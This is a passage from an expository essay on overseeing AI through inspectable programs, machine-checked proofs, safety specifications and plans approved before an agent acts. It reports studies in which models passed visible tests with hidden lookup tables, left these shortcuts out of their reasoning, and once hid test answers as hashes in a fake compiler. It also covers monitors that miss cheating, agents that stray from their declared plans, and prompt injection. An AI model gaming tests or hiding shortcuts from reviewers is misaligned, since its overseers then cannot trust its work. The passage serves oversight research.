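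Anyone who reads that line will notice the problem. A program that does only part of the work is harder to judge. For example, it might divide 84 by 12 without showing where the 84 came from. One way to check a program is to change an input and run it again. If each omelette had six eggs, the full program would return 14. The shorter program has no line for the number of eggs per omelette, so a reader would have to ask the model where the 84 came from.

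A model can take a related shortcut when it writes software that has to run many times. Engineers often judge a program by tests, each of which pairs an input with its expected output. A model that can see the tests can write a program that finds each test input in a lookup table and returns the output listed beside it. This program passes every test but fails on almost any other input.

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained two of Google's Gemma 3 models to repair faulty code. Each model received a broken program and a set of tests, wrote out its reasoning, and then gave a corrected program. Training rewarded it for passing the visible tests. The pass rate on those tests soon approached 100%, but the smaller model's pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%, while lookup tables became steadily more common.

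In one case, a broken program was meant to find a small pattern in a grid of symbols. The prompt included eight tests and told the model not to hard-code them as a lookup table. After ordinary training, the model listed in its reasoning unusual inputs that the program might not handle, and suggested comparing the pattern with successive parts of the grid. But the code it wrote compared the input with each of the eight test cases and returned the stored answer.

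Models trained this way almost never mentioned the lookup tables in their reasoning. Jia and colleagues also tried changing how training updates the model, for example by letting only the reasoning text contribute directly to the update. The model then usually disclosed the lookup tables, but it kept writing them.

*hacktrace* (2026) similarly shows how quickly test scores can diverge from correctness. In one set of ten training runs, seven ended with models that passed the visible tests at least 90% of the time but the full set less than 2% of the time. Two more runs collapsed and passed no tests. The only run that the researchers classed as honest passed the visible tests just 8% of the time.

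### The shortcut is in the code

These experiments provide the best argument for using programs as the bottleneck, although they also look bad for inspectable steps. Jia and colleagues found the lookup tables with software that searched the code for simple patterns. The shortcut didn't appear in the reasoning, but it was explicit in the code, which had a rule to return "Yes" if the input was case 1.

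An interpreter has only the program to work from, so any shortcut that affects the output must be in the code. A model can act on an influence that it leaves out of its chain of thought, but if its program passes the tests by looking up answers in a table, that table has to be in the program. The code doesn't show why the model chose to cheat, but a reviewer can reject the program without knowing that.

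A table can be harder to recognise than this one was. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 pieces of system software, including a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions a computer can run. In one attempt, OpenAI's Codex agent (a later product than the 2022 model of that name) ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and recorded their outputs. It then wrote a 2,900-line table and called it the compiler. The table stored each test program as a hash, a short code calculated from the program's text, so a reader would have seen rows of codes instead of the programs themselves.

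This "compiler" passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same attempt, a real compiler of 7,900 lines, passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software that managed the attempt kept the version that passed the most visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

Still, a 2,900-line table is odd in a compiler, and a programmer would probably have asked about it, but only if they opened the file.

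### Longer programs and tired reviewers

Zhao and colleagues argue that coding agents now write more than any developer can meaningfully review, so that in practice oversight comes down to the tests. They measured what the tests miss. The visible tests in their benchmark check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. They define the gap as

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

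where each s is the share of tests passed. A program that meets its specification should have a gap of zero.

Every model they tried could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew with the size of the task, measured by the length of a correct reference program. The gap that only one run in ten exceeded rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. The worst gap was 21 points in tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points in tasks over 25,000 lines. Length is only a rough guide, since it accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

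Few of these failures were deliberate exploits like the fake compiler. The most common kind came from features that worked separately but not together. In one database program, the code for joining two tables and the code for grouping rows each passed its own tests. But the grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had added, because the two shared no record of columns. The program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

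A reviewer would find this much harder to spot than a lookup table, because each part of the code looks reasonable by itself and the fault is that something is missing. Adding more visible tests doesn't reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points.

Their experiments concern tests and did not measure how much people miss as programs get longer. There is better evidence on automated reviewers. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 transcripts of coding sessions, just over half of which contained cheating. An AI agent wrote the transcripts, and three software engineers checked them and discarded about a fifth of the original set.

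OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the best reviewer, with an F1 score of 45 out of 100 when it read one transcript at a time. It scored 63 when it could compare several transcripts, most likely because cheating is easier to spot next to honest work. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 read transcripts one at a time, it never flagged an honest one, but it missed most of the cheating. These were the leading models in January 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since.

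The models were fairly good at identifying cheating that involved altered tests or code written to fit particular tests, with scores between 0.6 and 0.95. They scored only between 0 and 0.4 on cheating that depended on context, such as misusing a tool or exploiting leaked information. Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on both kinds, though the comparison somewhat favours people because human labels also supplied the right answers.

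The models made some of the same mistakes as hurried code reviewers. They tended to clear a transcript if the user in it had accepted the work, or if the agent had been open about its shortcut. They also attributed bad solutions to poor engineering. It is often hard to tell whether a bad solution came from poor engineering or a shortcut, and the difference doesn't matter to a user who needs a working database.

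Reading the code may still catch things that more tests would miss. Zhao and colleagues cite EvilGenie, a 2025 benchmark in which language models acting as judges detected cheating better than hidden tests did. A reader can also notice a suspicious line that no test reaches. But a hidden test exposes a lookup table even if nobody understands the code, so it seems sensible to use both checks, particularly for programs too long for anyone to read in full.

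### Choosing among programs that all work

A program can pass every test, contain no shortcut and still reflect a choice that nobody explained. Suppose the bank asks a language model to write the code that decides whether an applicant's income covers the repayments. The code has to average income over some period, and either three months or twelve would be an ordinary choice. Both give the same result for someone on a steady salary, but the three-month average leaves out the harvest income of a fruit picker who applies in spring.

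If the bank's tests include only steady salaries, both versions pass, and the interpreter runs either one as written. A model could choose three months with or without a hidden aim of excluding seasonal workers, and a reviewer who reads the number 3 can't tell whether the model had that aim.

She can still find out what the choice does by changing the 3 to a 12, rerunning last year's applications and seeing whose result changes. She doesn't need to understand the network to do this, but she has to suspect that line first, and a long program may contain hundreds of numbers like it.

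The bank also has to keep the program fixed. If the model wrote a new one for each applicant, as it does for each question in the experiments with Codex, it could use three months for one person and twelve for the next, and each program would look sensible by itself. With one program for everybody, the model makes the choice once, and reviewers can test it on thousands of files.

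## Formal logic and machine-checked proofs

An interpreter runs whatever program it gets, so a mistake in the program becomes a mistake in the answer. Software for formal logic can do more. A solver works out what follows from a set of formulas, and a proof checker checks whether every step of a proof is valid. In some systems, a language model writes the formulas and a solver does the reasoning. In others, the model writes the whole proof and a checker accepts or rejects it. In either case, someone still has to make sure that the formulas match the intended question.

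### From a puzzle to a formula

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *LOGIC-LM*, had a language model translate logic questions into formulas for a solver. In one of their examples, five books stand on a shelf and the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. The model writes:

blue_book ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, yellow_book ∈ {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, blue_book > yellow_book.

The numbers are positions counted from the left. Once the model has translated the other clues, the solver looks for an arrangement that satisfies them all. The formulas only describe the puzzle, so the model doesn't have to work out the steps that solve it, which it would have to do to write a Python program.

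On five collections of logic questions, this raised accuracy by an average of 18.4% over a chain of thought. Pan and colleagues say the reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the model had written blue_book < yellow_book, the solver would have reasoned validly from the wrong order of books. When a formula won't run, their system sends the solver's error message back to the model, which tries again. That catches a missing bracket but not a reversed sign, because the reversed formula still runs.

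The solver's output also has to be translated back into ordinary language. A solver might return "convertible: 1, tractor: 2, minivan: 3", which has to become "the convertible is the oldest". Pan and colleagues used fixed rules for the simple cases and a language model for some of the others, so an opaque step can follow the solver as well as precede it.

### When a solver helps

*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) compared the two approaches using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the best solver result for each task.

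| Task | Chain of thought | With a solver |
|---|---|---|
| Logic-grid puzzles, all sizes | 28.2 | 71.7 |
| Logic-grid puzzles, hard ones only | 8.9 | 62.1 |
| School maths with very large numbers | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| School maths worked backwards from the answer | 90.3 | 87.8 |
| Deriving a conclusion from everyday science facts | 81.8 | 27.4 |

The goal of the puzzles is to match each person, pet, colour and so on to a house. With six houses and six features, there are (6!)⁶ possible arrangements, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. A solver tries a value, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. GPT-4o tended to chain deductions instead of using trial and error, and it lost track of its reasoning in the larger puzzles.

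The last task needs hardly any search, but it depends on facts that people usually leave unsaid, and a solver can't use a fact that the translation omits. He and Wang conclude that solvers help when a problem has many possibilities to search and depends on little unstated knowledge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the sizes of these gaps are out of date, but the reason for them probably still holds.

The layout of the translation also affected accuracy. He and Wang showed the model an example in which each sentence of the problem appeared as a comment above its formula. On the puzzles, this raised accuracy with Python from 38.1% to 71.7%. This layout should also make the translation easier for a person to check, because they can compare one sentence with one formula at a time.

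### Three ways to mistranslate a step

Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language. One proposed use is to catch mistakes in a model's written reasoning by translating each step and testing whether the formal version is provable. This works only if the translator preserves mistakes, since a translator that corrected them would hide them from the check.

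In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested eight translators on this point. They took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had found free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 alter each step slightly to make it false. AI judges agreed that the change had worked in 97.8% of cases. Each translator then put both versions into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A separate program tried both to prove and to disprove every translation.

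A translation can fail in three ways. Error induction turns a valid step into a false statement, while silent correction turns an invalid step into a true one. Semantic drift changes a step's meaning, but a valid step still becomes a true statement and an invalid step still becomes a false one.

| Failure | Step in ordinary language | Formal version |
|---|---|---|
| Error induction | If a, b and c are the roots of x³ + 3x − 1, then a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 | If abc = 1, then a³ + b³ + c³ = 3 |
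| Silent correction | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 |
| Semantic drift | The line segment is 13 units long | 13 = 13 |

The first formal version is false because 1, −1 and −1 multiply to 1 but their cubes add up to −1. The translator had dropped the condition that the numbers are roots. The third row adapts a case in which GPT-5.2 received a false length of 12 units and wrote "12 = 12", which doesn't mention a line segment.

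Some silent corrections are much harder to see. In one step, x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5, and the conclusion was altered from the correct 3ˣ⁺² = 45 to 3ˣ⁺² = 51. A translator called Kimina kept the equations, including the false one, but declared x to be a whole number, so a reader who compared only the equations would miss the change. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false conclusion became provable.

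Cornish and colleagues combine the failures they can detect into one figure:

U = ½ · FNR + ½ · FPR + F.

FNR is the share of valid steps whose translation the program disproved, FPR is the share of altered steps whose translation it proved, and F is the share of all inputs that produced no usable Lean code. U is a lower bound on unfaithfulness, because the program can't prove or disprove every statement and U doesn't measure semantic drift. For example, a translator that turned every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

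Of the four translators built for this job, Goedel was the least likely to turn a valid step into a false one, and the only one to produce usable Lean more than 90% of the time on the three harder problem sets. But on those sets it also silently corrected more mistakes than any of the others. When Cornish and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2's subtle errors with cruder ones made by fixed rules, the share that Goedel turned into provable statements rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. They suspect the corrections come from training, since these translators are trained to produce correct Lean.

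General-purpose models corrected mistakes less often than the specialised ones, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a lower U than Goedel on every set. Their instructions, which said not to fix errors and gave examples of false statements translated as written, may have helped. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 once made the false equation "change = amount paid + total cost" trivially provable by writing it as both the assumption and the conclusion.

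### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

Finding a solution can be far harder than checking one. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed list by looking up only 44,850 pairs. If every pair are friends, the list is correct, no matter who produced it or how.

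A proof checker does the same for mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. The kernel applies the same check regardless of who wrote the proof, and rejects the proof if any step fails.

This makes an opaque generator much less of a problem than it was in Logic-LM, where a wrong formula led to a wrong answer. If people have stated the theorem in advance and the network supplies only the proof, the network may fail to produce a proof that the kernel accepts, but a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false theorem, even if the network is deceptive.

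The drawback of formal proofs is their length. Human mathematicians skip obvious steps, but Lean needs every one, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains. Formal proofs of major theorems therefore used to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the company's model Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in about eleven days.

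On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. Fast methods exist for the determinant, but the new proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method built from additions and multiplications is fast for the permanent.

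"Fast" here means that the number of operations grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of rows. Anthropic's proof shows that the permanent needs at least

2^(c · (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. Any fixed power nᵏ equals 2^(k · log n) when the logarithm is to base 2. However large k is, (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k · log n, so the permanent eventually needs more operations than any fixed power allows.

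Faisal reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026) that Anthropic's 70-page paper names Claude as its only author and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files. OpenAI's version has 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Few people will read that much code, and nobody can say in detail how either network came up with its argument, but neither fact affects whether the theorem is true.

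### What people still have to read

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean. As 新智元 points out, it can't check whether that theorem is the one people intended. For VP ≠ VNP, whether the two match depends on how the Lean files define a circuit, a calculation built from additions and multiplications. A circuit can reuse an intermediate result any number of times. If the definition had mistakenly left out reuse, the kernel would have accepted a proof of a weaker theorem under the same name.

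The choice of number system also matters. In some systems, 1 + 1 = 0, so plus and minus are the same and the permanent equals the determinant. Anthropic's theorem also covers these systems, but a proof about them has to use a different quantity because the permanent is easy to calculate there. A reader who expected the formal statement to mention only the permanent would have to understand why it doesn't.

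Reading the statement is still far less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release of ten AI results whose main claims are expressed in twelve formal statements, while the papers run to 249 pages. Readers also need to read the definitions behind the statements. They can test a definition on a case with a known answer, for example by asking for a Lean proof that the determinant has a small circuit. But according to noze, the release lists its review status as "agent-reviewed". If only AI agents compared the statements with the papers, an opaque system judged whether they match, which the kernel can't check.

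The axioms also need checking, because a contradictory set would make every statement provable. Lean can list the axioms a theorem relies on. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only the three standard ones and contains no "sorry", the word that marks a missing proof in Lean. The kernel could have a bug, but people can check the same proof with a second kernel that other programmers wrote.

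On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, new problems go through careful review before they join the benchmark, while software verifies the solutions automatically.

Public announcements can widen the gap between a theorem and what people take it to mean, even if the proof is valid. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI's published proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, covered less than the announcement had suggested.

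The gap is wider for software than for mathematics, because a specification, the formal statement of what a program must do, usually leaves many choices open. If the bank's specification required only that an applicant's average income cover the repayments, a program using either the three-month or the twelve-month average would satisfy it. A model with a hidden aim could therefore gain much more by helping to write the specification than by tampering with the proof.

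### A valid proof that skips Euclid's argument

A valid proof also doesn't have to explain anything. Lean treats all proofs of the same theorem as interchangeable, so it accepts a proof attributed to an author even if the author wouldn't recognize the argument. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* using Euclid's *Elements*, the ancient Greek geometry textbook.

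Proposition 6 of Book I of Euclid's *Elements* states that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal too. To prove this by contradiction, Euclid takes a triangle ABC with equal angles at B and C and supposes that side AB is longer than side AC. He then cuts AB at a point D so that DB is as long as AC. Triangles DBC and ACB now have two matching sides with equal angles between them, so they must be equal. But DBC lies inside ACB and is smaller, so they cannot be equal.

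Mao and colleagues show a Lean proof of the same proposition that takes a few lines. It works by flipping the triangle over and laying the copy on the original, which shows that the sides match. The proof is valid, but it uses neither point D nor the contradiction, so it doesn't show whether Euclid's own argument works.

They propose five conditions that a formal proof must meet to follow a written one:

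- The segments of the written proof, put back together in order, must make up the whole text.
- Each segment must make exactly one claim.
- The formal version of each claim and its assumptions must mean the same as the original.
- The formal claims must come in the same order as the written ones.
- Any earlier proposition that the author cites must appear before the claim it supports.

A script can check the first condition and the last two, but the other two need an expert's judgement. Mao and colleagues say that meeting all five is still not enough, because the conditions can't capture everything the author meant. They also argue that complete faithfulness is impossible, because written proofs leave gaps and a formal proof that kept them would not be valid.

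Their system, Pistis, uses an AI agent to write proofs that meet these conditions for the first three books. Fourteen reviewers compared a sample from Book I with an earlier formal version, without knowing which was which. They rated the new proofs 4.52 on average for following Euclid's steps, compared with 3.68 for the earlier ones, and preferred them overall in 62.2% of comparisons.

By following the text so closely, Pistis also found at least 52 gaps in it, including two wrong citations in the English edition. One sentence in Book III describes cutting a line in half but cites the proposition about cutting an angle in half. An automatic prover free to take any route could have proved the same result without exposing the error.

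Even Pistis matches a formal proof only to the written argument. If a language model had written that argument, the match would not show how the network arrived at it. Mathematicians can often accept this. In a dialogue on the blog Computational Complexity, one of its two writers says that he hasn't read the 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that people mostly read proofs to learn techniques. But a loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused her, and a proof that the refusal complies with the bank's rules may not tell her.

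### Proving that an AI system is safe

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose extending proof from mathematics to the effects of AI systems on the world. They criticize current practice mainly because testing can miss rare or deliberately hidden faults. For example, a developer could plant a backdoor that is practically impossible to find without knowing its trigger. They compare AI to bridges in the 1870s, when engineers had no good theory of why bridges stand and about a quarter of bridges collapsed within the decade.

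A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the AI meets the specification, or at least gives a reliable bound on the probability that it doesn't.

For an AI that designs drugs, the verifier could only prove facts about the output without a world model, such as that the AI never proposes a molecule from a list of known poisons. With a world model, it could prove that any molecule the AI proposes has less than a certain chance of harming a patient. The AI can remain as opaque as before, because the proof is about what it does and not how it works. Lean offers mathematicians the same advantage.

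But unlike a theorem about matrices, a proof that a drug is safe depends on facts about patients. If the world model is wrong about how a molecule affects the liver, the proof can be valid even though the drug is dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not settle whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells that have to come from data.

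### Opacity in the world model and the specification

One objection is that this plan only moves the opacity from the AI to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank both by how much safety they would provide. A trained simulator that nobody can read is near the bottom of the scale for world models. Causal models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect that systems that deal with people or the economy will need models produced by machine learning.

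Specifications have the same difficulty. A rule against collisions is fairly easy to write, but "never give harmful advice" is not, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person and the situation. An intermediate option is to write the top level of the specification in logic and use neural networks to determine what words such as "harm" refer to. The proof would then depend on a symbol whose meaning is learned, much as a proof about "pedestrians" does in a self-driving car.

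Dalrymple and colleagues answer a related objection, that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Their first reply is that a model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that the AI is safe for n steps. The AI should then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, this gives 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The formula is sound, but the verifier can't determine ε. Someone has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world, which requires some of the testing that the proof was supposed to improve on.

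Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of endangering humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. Even if they are right, this shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside a network's weights, and not that people could read it. They also doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both interpretable and highly accurate.

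They get around this by having the model list everything a person might do, without predicting which, and requiring a proof that covers every case. People can read the list and argue about what is missing. The drawback is excessive caution, since a car that has to be safe whatever a pedestrian does may have to crawl past every pavement.

Their last reply seems the strongest. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. A hospital can then challenge an assumption about the liver that would otherwise exist only in a network's training data. This works only for models that people can read, so the reply supports the upper part of their scale but not the unreadable simulator.

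In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues noted that formal proofs were often hard to produce even for simple programs, and hoped that AI would make them easier. The 2026 results in mathematics suggest that it has. World models are less advanced. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should learn a predictive model of their surroundings together with a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can use. It cites research in which agents learned such models with a measurable error, which would help estimate ε. But the paper sets out a research programme rather than a working system. Better provers also do not make "harm" easier to define.

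### Checking each translation as it runs

Many of these failures happen during translation from one language to another. Kirsch (2026), in *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers*, describes a system that tests its translations while it answers a question. A user might ask whether a variable in a program can equal 42 when the program fails. To find out, the system translates the program through several formal languages until it reaches one that a solver can handle. AI agents wrote all the translators, and nobody reviewed the code for correctness.

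To test a translator T on a program p, the system runs p directly with an interpreter I_A. It also runs the translation T(p) with a second interpreter, I_B, and converts the resulting record back into the terms of the original language with a function Λ. In the simplest case, the two records must agree:

π(I_A(p)) = π(Λ(I_B(T(p)))).

Here π selects the details that the translator must preserve, such as the contents of the processor's registers. If the records differ, the translation fails the check, and the translator stops instead of producing a wrong result without warning. The system then reports the first step at which the records differ and the detail that differs.

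In one test, a two-instruction program jumped to an address that held no instruction. The original halted at the next step, but the translation recorded it as still running. The check reported the step and the word "halted", which helped locate the fault in the translator. Three separately written translators had the same fault, so agreement between them would have wrongly suggested that they were correct.

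Passing the check shows only that the translation was right for that program and those inputs. Some translations have no check. People write many of these programs in C, which the system can't run, so its tests begin only after an ordinary compiler has translated the C into machine code.

How much a user has to trust also depends on the answer. If the solver finds that the variable can equal 42, it supplies inputs that should produce that value, and the system runs the machine code on them. If 42 appears, mistakes in the translators or the solver no longer matter, and the user has to trust little more than the interpreter that ran the code. If the solver finds that the variable can never equal 42, no single run can confirm it. The user then relies on the translation checks, a second route through different translators, and a certificate that a separate program can verify. Safety guarantees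 are usually of this second kind, because they are claims that something never happens.

Kirsch's check works by running the original, so it can't be applied to the translation that caused trouble in Logic-LM and FaithformBench, where the original is an English sentence. A person can still test a formal rule on cases where she already knows what the English requires. If the bank's rule says "covers the repayments", she can invent a fruit picker who earns most of her income in August and see whether the formula gives the result the bank intended.

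## Plans approved before an agent acts

If a formula or program is wrong, someone may notice the error before anyone acts on the answer. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools, can send emails, make payments and operate machines, so its mistakes can do harm immediately. In the plan-then-execute design, the model writes a full plan, a person or a fixed rule approves it, and then ordinary software called a runtime carries it out. Here the plan is the inspectable bottleneck, the model is the generator and the runtime is the executor. Approval helps only if the runtime carries out the plan that was approved and the approver would recognise a bad one.

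### Moving magnets at a particle accelerator

*Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes a system of this kind. The system, also called Osprey, runs in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a US particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. In one test, it was asked to measure whether adjusting the insertion devices, magnets with a gap that operators can widen or narrow, changes the size of the beam. Osprey had to look up the widest and narrowest settings each gap had reached over a three-day period, then move the gap from one to the other and back while measuring the beam.

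Osprey handles a request in five stages:

1. A language model turns the conversation into a task description.
2. The model considers each available tool separately and keeps the relevant ones.
3. It writes a complete plan that states what each step needs from earlier steps.
4. If planning mode is on, Osprey pauses so that the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps.
5. The runtime carries out the plan, pausing for approval before any step that controls the machine.

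Plan review is optional, but at the accelerator, approval is required before the agent controls the machine. The plan for the magnets was to find the right control channels among more than 10,000, retrieve the past settings, write and run a measurement script, and plot the results. Hellert and colleagues say a task like this would typically take an expert a couple of hours.

The operator reviews this plan before the measurement script exists. A language model writes the script during the run, using settings that an earlier step found. Osprey can show the operator the code for approval before running it. This second approval can cover details that the plan left out, but only if the operator reads the code. If a step fails, Osprey may retry it or write a new plan. Hellert and colleagues don't say whether the operator has to approve the new plan.

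### Plans that agents read but don't follow

Osprey's runtime works through the plan step by step. Many other agents receive their plan only as text to refer to as they choose each action, and nothing forces them to follow it. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference enforcement makes. They gave three language models tasks from four benchmarks covering simulated household chores, websites and software repair. In one condition, the agent wrote a plan and could refer to it while working. In another, a runtime enforced the plan's structure by starting each step itself.

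For plans that agents only had in view, software compared each plan with what the agent did. A run counted as following the plan if every step the software could check happened in order, even with other actions in between. Agents followed the plan in 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks and in 42% to 68% on the fourth, WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. On household chores, they followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are rough because the software agreed only modestly with human annotators, though about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

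The table gives the results for one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All figures are percentages.

| Tasks | Kept to a plan in view | Success, plan in view | Success, fixed plan enforced | Success, best enforced design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 27.4 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 91.8 |
| Websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Websites (WebArena) | 67.9 | 47.2 | 37.2 | 58.0 |
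| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4 | 36.0 | 37.2 | 44.2 |

The jump from 48% to 92% on household chores came from a design that carries out several plans and lets an AI judge pick the best outcome, so it is weaker evidence for enforcing plans than it appears. An agent can't move an accelerator's magnets in three different ways and keep only the best outcome. Another enforced design rewrites the rest of the plan after each step, so an approver would have seen only the first version. The fixed plan is the design that matches plan approval. For this model, it gained much less and did worse on WebArena, probably because it can't adapt to an unexpected page.

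The runtime guarantees that enforced steps run in order, so Oota and colleagues did not measure this, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish them. On household chores, agents completed every step of a fixed plan in only 54% to 73% of tasks before reaching the limit on actions. A plan to move a magnet and then move it back could be safe if completed but leave the magnet in the wrong place if the agent stopped halfway.

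*SPA* (2026) describes a stricter system that approves plans by rule. It checks the whole plan against a policy on where information may flow, and then an interpreter that can't add, remove or reorder steps runs the plan. The planner gets only one attempt per request. If it could keep revising a rejected plan, it might eventually produce one that was still unsafe but passed the check.

### Whether people notice a bad plan

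Programmers use plan modes in coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. For *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), Kumar, Dutta and colleagues built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel and tested it with 24 spreadsheet users. It asked clarifying questions and then showed a plan of up to seven one-sentence steps, which users could edit. Each participant did one task with the plan mode and a similar one with an agent that started work immediately.

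Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, and only 2 edited it directly rather than through the chat. Reading the plan prompted just 7% of the new requirements that people gave in plan mode, while the agent's questions prompted 37%. The finished spreadsheets were much the same in both modes. Participants still generally preferred the plan mode, and 14 praised the ability to edit or rearrange the steps, though hardly anyone had used it. Kumar and colleagues did not plant mistakes in the plans, so some people may have left a plan alone because it was good. But the study shows that people can feel in control of an agent without changing what it does.

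In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 participants used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. Three of the six initial plans had faults. Some participants could edit the plan, some could supervise each step, some could do both and some could do neither. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted one with a lower rating.

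Taking part helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during the run, although in some tasks it made the plan worse. It did not make people better at judging when to trust the agent. He et al. suggest that people trusted the agent when it was wrong because its plans looked plausible. The agent used GPT-3.5, which is very weak by current standards, so its plans probably had more obvious faults than a current model's would.

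A plan can also look good and still fail. Oota and colleagues had an AI judge rate plans for household chores from 0 to 3. When the agent merely had the plans in view, DeepSeek's plans averaged 2.84, but the agent completed only 48% of the tasks. The correlation between a plan's rating and its success never exceeded 0.18 within any combination of model and design. Most ratings were near the maximum, which would weaken any correlation, but this also means the judge rarely gave low ratings to plans that later failed.

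Reviewing the agent's actions afterwards doesn't solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each with Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose plans users can edit. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though participants could edit the plan and check the work.

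In the second study, participants judged whether finished answers were correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had seemed reasonable. This is worrying for plan approval, because a plan describes a process in even less detail. In the third study, people found errors faster with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports similar overconfidence among 36 people who supervised a coding agent and missed defects that caused no visible failure.

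Reviewers' attention is also limited. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who face one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make an agent less safe. This is a reason to have people approve one plan rather than every action in it. But people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own view, so an operator might do better to write down the main steps and dangers she expects before opening the plan.

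None of these studies measured how often experts caught a dangerous step inserted into a plan. Hellert and colleagues report no such test at the accelerator either. The evidence gives reason to doubt that approval alone reliably stops bad plans, but it doesn't show how often a trained operator would miss one.

### Keeping outside text out of the plan

An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to prevent this (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). It uses two language models, a planner and a reader (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026). The planner sees the user's request but no outside data, and it writes a complete program before anything else happens. The reader extracts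 information from outside text but can't change the program.

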